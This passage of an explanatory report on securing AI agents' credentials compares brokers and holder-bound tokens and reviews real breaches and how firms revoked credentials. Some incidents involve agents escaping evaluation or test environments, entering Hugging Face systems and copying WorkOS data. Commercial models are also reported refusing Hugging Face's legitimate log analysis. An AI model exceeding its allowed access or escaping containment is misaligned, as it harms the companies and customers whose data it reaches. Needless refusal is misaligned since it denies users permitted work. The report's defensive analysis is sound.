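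| Someone sets up a connection incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

The estimates fall most for threats that require the attacker to obtain the credential. The estimate for excessive power falls only from 20 to 15, because a connection that can delete every server is just as destructive when a broker holds the key. The estimate for prompt injection falls by about half, but the researchers ran no injection attacks and consider such a test the most valuable next step.

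### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, one who completely controls what the model writes. It examines whether that attacker can exceed the permissions that someone explicitly gave the agent.

In a system built to represent common practice, the main agent has one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. The model decides whether an action is allowed. All four attacks tried on this system succeeded: misusing a legitimate permission, reusing a stolen token, obtaining wider permissions, and taking over a sub-agent with more access than its task required.

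The researchers also examined three popular frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, and read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricted a hijacked agent by default, though none is presented as an authorization system and developers can add their own checks. MCP, which they judged from its specification, did somewhat better because it ties each token to one service. The paper is inconsistent about whether MCP supports revocation, since one table gives it partial credit and another gives it none.

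Their own broker is about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each delegation, ties the token to the receiving agent's identity and checks it on every call. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design, including one that used a token derived from a revoked token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

The test of reach used an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something to use it on. It simulated a compromised sub-agent in 2,000 random scenarios. With the broad credential, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario, but with the broker it could perform only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5.

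The size of the drop depends on how large the researchers made the environment. If it had only 81 possible actions, a drop to 1.5 would be a 98% reduction instead of more than 99.9%. As they point out, the more useful result is that reach under the broker depends on the task and doesn't grow as the firm adds services. The test confirms that the code enforces the limits it receives, but it doesn't show that a firm could set such narrow limits for real office work.

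An attacker may also need only one action. The broker checks the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status, so it can stop misuse of an otherwise valid token only if the restrictions forbid that action. For example, it would keep a hijacked assistant from mailing a contract to a stranger only if the restrictions limited the recipients.

Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, not counting the extra network trip that a proxy adds to every call. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They tested a separate demonstration version that they haven't released, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

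### Tokens that only their holder can use

An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. A holder-bound token works only if the sender also proves it has a particular secret key. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth standard for this, the agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the token's issuer, which binds the token to it. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature. With mutual TLS, another way to bind a token, the agent proves its identity with a certificate when it connects, and the service accepts the token only if it is bound to that certificate.

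If the company that hosts the customer records leaks a holder-bound token, whoever finds it can't use it without the private key, which never left the assistant's host. Unlike revocation, this protects the firm even if nobody notices the leak.

Theft from the credential store is harder to prevent, because a thief who finds the private key in a file beside the token can copy both. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this limit in their own broker, which accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also authenticate as the victim. Ganesan's proposed design keeps private keys in secure hardware that signs requests but never releases the keys. Each signature includes a counter that must always increase. If a service receives a counter value that hasn't increased, it treats the key as cloned and revokes the credential.

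Malicious software on the same computer could still send signing requests to the hardware. Ganesan's design refuses requests from programs it didn't launch, but an intruder with administrator rights could defeat that check.

Neither kind of key storage stops a hijacked agent, because the agent has the right key and signs the attacker's request itself. The signature proves which agent sent the request but not whose instructions it was following. Ganesan acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still misuse any service it has permission to use.

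A broker and a holder-bound token therefore protect against different breaches:

| Breach | Ordinary token held by the agent | Holder-bound token with a hardware key | Proxy that holds an ordinary credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service leaks the credential | Anyone can use it | The finder can't use it | Anyone can use it |
| A thief copies the agent's files | The thief can use it anywhere | The thief can't use it on another machine | The thief finds no service credentials |
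| An attacker hijacks the agent | Everything in the token's scope is available | Everything in the token's scope is available | Everything the broker's rules allow is available |

A firm can combine the two by having the broker itself use holder-bound tokens, but only at services that check the proof.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A broker stores many credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Hartman's main example is LiteLLM, a gateway that holds a company's keys for many AI providers and attaches the right one to each request.

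On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python software. They used a stolen publishing token, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). LiteLLM believed the intrusion began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a university notice that quotes the company. The malicious versions ran code that collected cloud credentials, keys for AI models, database passwords and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. The code also spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run a company's software, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

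FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch discovered it partly because of a bug in the attackers' code, which kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's computer. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion.

Accounts conflict on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that it was about 40 minutes. Integrity360 says the discovery came 69 minutes after the first version appeared and 56 minutes after the second. A clean version was available by March 30, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but installing it didn't revoke any credentials. The owner of an infected machine had to replace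 every credential the thief could have read there.

Hartman reports that the attackers took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Both figures are estimates for the attackers' whole campaign, which extended beyond LiteLLM, so they don't show how many LiteLLM users lost credentials.

The March attack is also weaker evidence against brokers than Hartman suggests. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. The malicious code took whatever credentials it found on the machines that installed it, and could have done the same from any popular package.

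A second incident seems closer to a compromise of the gateway itself. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on October 21 attackers released another version of LiteLLM that stole credentials, this time through both PyPI and the Docker registry. LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack. The separate version for enterprise customers was unaffected.

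Hosted platforms carry the same risk. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised the affected users to replace their secrets, although the intruder may not have copied all of them.

Hartman rates a compromise of the broker as a critical threat and tries to limit it by dividing the broker in two. One part approves requests but has no access to the credentials, and the other handles the credentials but can't approve requests. The second part still has to load a credential into memory to use it, and an intruder there could copy it then. The design also includes decoy credentials that no legitimate program should use. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm, which could alert the owner before the thief has used many of the real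 ones.

### Trusting a broker and trusting an alias provider

A proxy, like an alias provider, is a single point of trust. It can read everything that passes between an agent and its services, and if it fails, every connection through it stops.

A break-in at a broker is worse than one at an alias provider because the broker stores credentials. A thief who copied SEAL's database would get users' mailbox addresses, which are mainly useful for sending unwanted mail, whereas credentials stolen from the firm's broker can be used to read its documents, make payments and delete its servers. The aliases would also be useless without the provider's server, but the stolen credentials work directly at each service. The thief could therefore keep using them even after the firm shut down the broker and its assistants lost access.

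However, the credentials were already concentrated before the firm had a broker, because each assistant kept eight of them in its own store, on a machine that also processed messages from strangers. Moving them to a broker puts all 24 in one place, but the broker doesn't need a language model to check its rules and forward requests, so an attacker can't hijack it by hiding instructions in an email. A malicious software update can still compromise it.

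A broker can also cause interruptions without any attack. Hartman's design issues no credentials when an essential part of the broker is down, because continuing without checks would be unsafe. In an emergency, two people can together authorize a bypass, which expires after 30 minutes by default.

The firm could reduce both risks by running a separate broker for each assistant. If a thief stole the credentials in the office assistant's broker, the owner would revoke those eight and the other two assistants could keep working. This works only if the firm has issued each assistant its own eight credentials, 24 in all. If the three brokers held copies of the same eight, revoking them would also cut off the other two assistants until the owner updated their brokers.

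## What was revoked in real breaches

Companies that publish accounts of stolen credentials have usually revoked more than one credential. In some breaches in 2025 and 2026, the company started with a narrow revocation and then had to widen it. Often the attacker had already copied data, which revoking credentials could not undo.

### Hundreds of separate tokens at one vendor

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to find potential buyers. It sends the information it collects to other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Each business approves the connections it wants, and Drift stores the resulting OAuth tokens. A token for one company's Salesforce account doesn't open another company's. This is close to the proposed separation, except that one vendor held all the tokens.

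An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connected services, according to a Salesloft update quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what the attacker and the companies did next:

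| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The attacker begins copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 | The attacker reads mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 | Last known theft of Salesforce data |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 | Google publishes its findings |
| 28 | Google revokes the tokens for Drift Email and warns customers about every other connected service |

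The tokens revoked on August 20 all belonged to one application, so the two companies could cancel them centrally without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. But they did so 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so the attacker may already have finished.

Larsen and colleagues judged that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker copied the data, then searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. After the Drift token, the next credentials to revoke were any keys that employees had typed into support cases, and each customer had to find its own. Google advised searching for text such as "AKIA", which marks the identifier of a long-lived Amazon key. The attacker had deleted the search jobs, but the logs survived, and customers could ask Salesforce for the exact queries. With those queries, a customer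 could check the records the attacker had copied instead of replacing every key it owned.

The revocation of August 20 was also too narrow. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google later found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email. These remained valid for 19 days after their first known misuse, including eight days after the Salesforce tokens had stopped working. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The services included Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

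Customers also lost time because Salesloft's August 20 alert asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security points out. A customer who followed the instructions had no reason to search its records for exposed keys. Workday, which makes business software, learned of the problem on August 23. It disconnected Drift and invalidated the tokens, then found that the attacker had already reached its data.

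### One build credential, then every token

Railway, the hosting company that warned customers about their Google Cloud keys in October 2026, also began with a narrow revocation. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker obtained a credential belonging to the servers that build customers' programs. The attacker broke in at 07:28 UTC on October 20. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked and replaced the credential at 17:28. Detection took six and a half hours and the decision to revoke another three and a half, so the exposure lasted about ten hours.

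Railway had intended the credential only for finishing builds. But an internal scheduling system accepted it for much wider access, and the attacker used it to read records of other builds, including some of their secrets. The attacker also downloaded a copy of Railway's own source code. Railway didn't know this when it revoked the credential. It believed it had contained the attack and let customers start building again.

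The attacker's agents used the source code to learn how Railway's systems worked and where to look for other weaknesses. The attacker got back in by a second route. Railway expelled the attacker at 09:24 on October 21 and invalidated every user session and token that evening. Over the whole attack, the attacker decrypted stored secrets from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

Revoking more credentials on October 20 would have prevented the second entry only if that entry depended on another stolen credential. Replacing credentials doesn't fix a software flaw or erase what an attacker has learned from the code.

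### Replacing credentials as a precaution

In July 2026, AI agents spent a weekend inside part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and took several credentials that its services used. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. Within days, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company also recommended that users replace their access tokens, although it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

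Hugging Face had language models analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out which credentials the agents had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models the company tried first refused the task because the log contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company and avoided creating another copy to protect at an outside provider.

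A log like this can show which credentials an attacker took in the actions it recorded. It is weaker evidence that the attacker read no others, which is a reason to replace a wider set of credentials in a second round.

On November 9 and 10, an intruder used one compromised credential to obtain some Apify customers' account credentials and enter their accounts, according to Apify's *Security incident* (2026). Apify, which runs programs that collect data from websites, noticed on November 11 and cut off the intruder's access. It then revoked some connections to outside services, although its investigation had not found that an attacker could use them. Customers whose programs came from private GitHub repositories had to reconnect GitHub.

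Apify also warned customers about data stores that their owners leave open, which anyone who knows the ID can read. Revoking credentials would not change that setting, so an intruder who noted the ID while inside an account could return to the data without a token, as with the sharing link that the hijacked office assistant created.

On November 2, an attacker obtained some of the infrastructure credentials of GitBook, which hosts technical documentation. According to GitBook's *Security incident* (2026), the company detected the attack immediately but still went straight to replacing every credential and secret in its infrastructure and invalidating all customers' API tokens. Even with quick detection, an automated attacker can copy a great deal in a few minutes.

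GitBook also took its app and its private documentation sites offline. APIStatus.watch's *GitBook outage* (2026) recorded a major outage of just over seven hours the next day, from 05:19 to 12:34 UTC. Revocation was only part of the cause, because GitBook was also closing the vulnerabilities the attacker had used. Still, the response clearly failed the second test of containment, because customers whose tokens nobody had touched also lost service.

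### Keys that only the customer could replace

GitBook could cancel the API tokens it had issued, but customers had also given it secrets from other companies to connect their tools. GitBook could not cancel those secrets, so it had to ask customers to replace them.

At Northflank, a cloud hosting company, most of the revocation was up to customers. They stored their keys there in environment variables. Northflank (2026) published this timeline for October 30:

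| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:43 | An alert arrives from the security firm Wiz |
| 12:02 | Northflank makes a first change to its network rules |
| 13:40 | It tells customers to replace their environment variables |
| 13:58 | It tells them to assume the attackers have decrypted all of them |
| 15:12 | It reports that several customers' AI keys have been used |

Changing the network rules could keep the attackers out of Northflank, but they could still use a copied key directly with the AI company that issued it. Northflank told customers to revoke their old keys with the issuing companies and to check their bills for unexpected use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Creating a new key and adding it to Northflank would not have been enough, because the old one would still have worked. The platform reported a major outage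 until 1 a.m. German time, more than ten hours after the first public warning, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026).

Two days later, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies' software, gave a much narrower warning. Allam (2026) wrote in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had gained access to some organizations' environment variables, and that the company had emailed the owners of all the affected accounts. Other customers did not need to replace their keys. Warning only the affected customers saves the rest needless work if the company has identified them all, but any customer it missed would keep using an exposed key without knowing. Salesloft's first estimate of who was affected, for example, left some customers out.

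Railway's *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) recommended that all users replace their keys, even though early evidence indicated that only a subset was affected. Railway also asked AI companies to revoke all the keys without waiting for customers. The attacker had decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces, so complying would mostly have revoked keys that were still secret. Railway had paused all deployments at the time, so customers who needed to redeploy a program to use a new key had to wait.

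These incidents were part of a wave that affected at least nine platforms in October alone, according to a count by Wiz that KIberblick reported. A breach at another platform, the coding tool OpenCode, may have exposed the AI keys of 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Cooper and colleagues believe Railway's attacker wanted AI keys to sell. Stolen keys that are easy to sell are likely to be used quickly, so customers who wait for their platform to confirm a theft may act too late.

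Keeping each Northflank customer's keys separate limited the damage, because a key stolen from one customer gave no access to another's AI account. But, as in any theft of a credential store, separation didn't reduce the number of keys that needed replacing.

### Data copied before the revocation

WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' software, kept its revocation fairly narrow. The breach involved one weak credential for an internal tool used by its sales staff. The tool gathered data from the company's sales, customer support and messaging systems, so the credential gave access to material from all of them. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an outsider's AI agent first got into the tool on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. An employee noticed the unusual activity only after the copying had ended.

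Over October 30 and 31, WorkOS secured the tool's login, revoked or replaced the credentials of the connected services, and restricted access to its other internal tools. According to WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company found no evidence that the agent had reached its login products, so it could leave them running. The revocation prevented further copying through the connected services but did not affect the contact details and conversation summaries the agent already had.

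WorkOS was unusually lucky that a security researcher then came forward and explained that the agent, which ran the ARTEX framework, had escaped from a test environment. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the activity came from the researcher's agent. The researcher also told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared. That assurance, rather than the revocation, is the main reason to think the copied data will do no further harm.

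Defang, which helps developers run software in the cloud, took longer to find its breach. On November 12, an attacker copied the credentials Defang uses to run its service and downloaded its main database. The visible activity lasted about four and a half hours, but Defang did not confirm the theft until November 23, according to its *Security incident* (2026). The credentials stayed valid until Defang replaced them. Some could also have given access to the code and cloud accounts of customers who had installed Defang's GitHub app, so those customers had to make their own checks. LiteLLM also left a master key unrevoked, and attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious release, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

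Notion, the note-taking service, acted within hours but couldn't fully contain a breach at Fireworks, an outside AI provider. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on November 4 it deleted everything it had stored there. Four days later, it learned that the intruders had also taken conversations with Notion's assistant, affecting fewer than 1% of workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

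Some users may have pasted passwords or API keys into those conversations. Cutting off Fireworks didn't cancel those credentials, so Notion told affected customers to replace any they had pasted. For most of the affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, but someone who found a pasted key may be able to use it without that information.

### Where a narrow revocation came close

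None of these breaches clearly shows one revoked credential ending the whole problem, but Google's response to the theft of the Drift Email tokens came closest. Google identified the affected users and revoked the specific tokens granted to that application. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker could have read only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not others in the same organization. Revoking those tokens was therefore enough to close this route into the mailboxes.

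The revocation came 19 days after the attacker had used the tokens, and the attacker may have kept whatever mail they opened. Google also switched off the whole connection between Workspace and Drift during the investigation, so customers whose tokens were safe lost the feature too.

The search company Elastic benefited more clearly from separate tokens. It used Drift, but its investigation found that the attacker had not affected its Salesforce account. The breach exposed only one email account, which was connected through Drift Email. A single credential for both services would have put the customer records in Salesforce at risk too.

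Separate credentials can also let a company cut off one supplier. In May 2026, Mintlify, another documentation host, responded to a breach at its supplier Composio by revoking all credentials associated with Composio. Mintlify also tried to revoke related customer credentials and checked that the breach had not spread to its own systems. This response was broader than revoking one credential but much narrower than GitBook's.

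These cases are probably underreported. When a company revokes a leaked token before anyone uses it, it may have no affected customers to warn and little reason to publish a report. Cloudflare, for example, automatically revokes tokens found on GitHub and then emails the owner. A breach that exposes thousands of customers' keys is much harder to keep quiet, because the customers have to replace them.

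If companies publish failures more often than successes, the public record will make revoking one credential look less effective than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that revoking one credential is enough in 900 out of 1,000 leaks, and that companies publish 1% of those successes and half of the 100 failures. The public record would then contain nine successes and 50 failures, a success rate of about 15% when the real rate was 90%. Nobody knows the actual figures, so published breaches can show how revoking one credential fails but not how often.

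The sample is also skewed towards companies that store credentials for many customers. It contains many thefts from shared stores but provides little evidence about a service that leaks one assistant's token, or an attacker who hijacks an agent without taking any credentials.

### Choosing between one, several and all

After a breach, someone has to decide about each credential that the attacker might have copied. If p is the chance that the attacker has it, L the loss if the attacker uses it and C the cost of replacing it immediately, replacement is worthwhile when

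**p × L > C**

or, put another way, when p is greater than C ÷ L. This is a simplification, and none of the companies described using it, but it helps to explain their decisions. The office firm might make these estimates for three of its credentials:

| Credential | Cost of replacing it now | Loss if a thief uses it | Replace if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar token | $20 | $1,000 | 2% |
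| Customer-records token | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Cloud-hosting key (replacement stops some servers) | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |

Suppose a reliable log shows that the thief took only the customer-records token. The firm might put the chance that each of the others was stolen at 0.5% and leave them in place. If the log is missing, the firm might put the chance at 10% for all three, and should then replace them all. The costs and losses are the same in both cases, so whether the firm can limit the revocation to one token depends only on the quality of the log.

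By the same calculation, Railway's advice was reasonable. If misuse of an AI key could cost $20,000, a 1.85% chance of theft is an expected loss of $370, probably more than the cost of replacing the key. Replacing it would therefore have made sense even for a customer who knew that the attacker had decrypted at most 1.85% of workspaces. On October 21, customers didn't have the 1.85% figure, and a reasonable estimate of the risk was higher.

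When credentials are easy to replace, a company can revoke them on very little evidence. After a breach in August 2026, Cypress, which provides software for testing websites, cancelled customers' sign-in authorizations as a precaution. The only effect on users was that they might have to sign in again. Cypress did not revoke the keys that customers use to record test results, because it had found during its review that they were unaffected. Customers who had put secrets in their test settings or results still had to replace those secrets themselves.

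A platform that tells every customer to replace every key leaves most of the work to them, but it would take much of the blame if it failed to warn someone. This gives it a reason to warn widely. GitBook's case was different because its caution led to a seven-hour outage that affected the company as well as its customers.

Responders also have to decide what to revoke before the evidence is complete. They can revoke the credentials they know about and widen the revocation later, as Salesloft and Railway did, but the attacker can act in the meantime. Railway's attacker returned in less than a day. Cooper and colleagues describe the incident as a contest of speed between agents. A company facing such an attacker may have to revoke broadly first and learn afterwards which revocations it needed.

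### The breaches compared

The table covers the seven incidents for which the companies' own reports give the most detail about credentials. "Separate" means that a credential for one customer or service gave no access to another.

| Breach | Credentials exposed | Separate? | When revoked | How broadly | What outlasted the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce, email and other accounts | Yes, but one vendor stored them all | Salesforce tokens on August 20, email tokens on August 28 | All Salesforce tokens, then a warning about every connected service | Copied records, and any keys they contained |
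| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Several credentials used by its own services | Not stated | By July 16 | The affected ones, then others as a precaution | Anything copied from internal datasets |
| Railway, October 2026 | A build credential, then customers' stored secrets | The build credential gave wider access than intended | Build credential on October 20, all sessions and tokens on October 21 | One, then all | Copied source code, and customers' outside keys until someone revoked them |
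| WorkOS, October 2026 | A weak credential for an internal tool | No, it opened data from several systems | October 30–31 | The connected services | Copied contact details and conversation summaries, which the researcher reported deleting |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Customers' environment variables, including AI keys | Yes, by customer, but stored on one platform | Left to customers from October 30 | All | Each outside key until its owner revoked it |
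| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | Environment variables of some organizations | Yes, by customer, but stored on one platform | Left to customers, whom it had emailed by November 1 | Affected customers only | Each outside key until its owner revoked it |
| GitBook, November 2026 | Infrastructure credentials, and possibly customers' tokens and secrets | Customers' tokens were separate | November 2–3 | All of its own credentials and all customers' API tokens | Outside secrets until customers replaced them |
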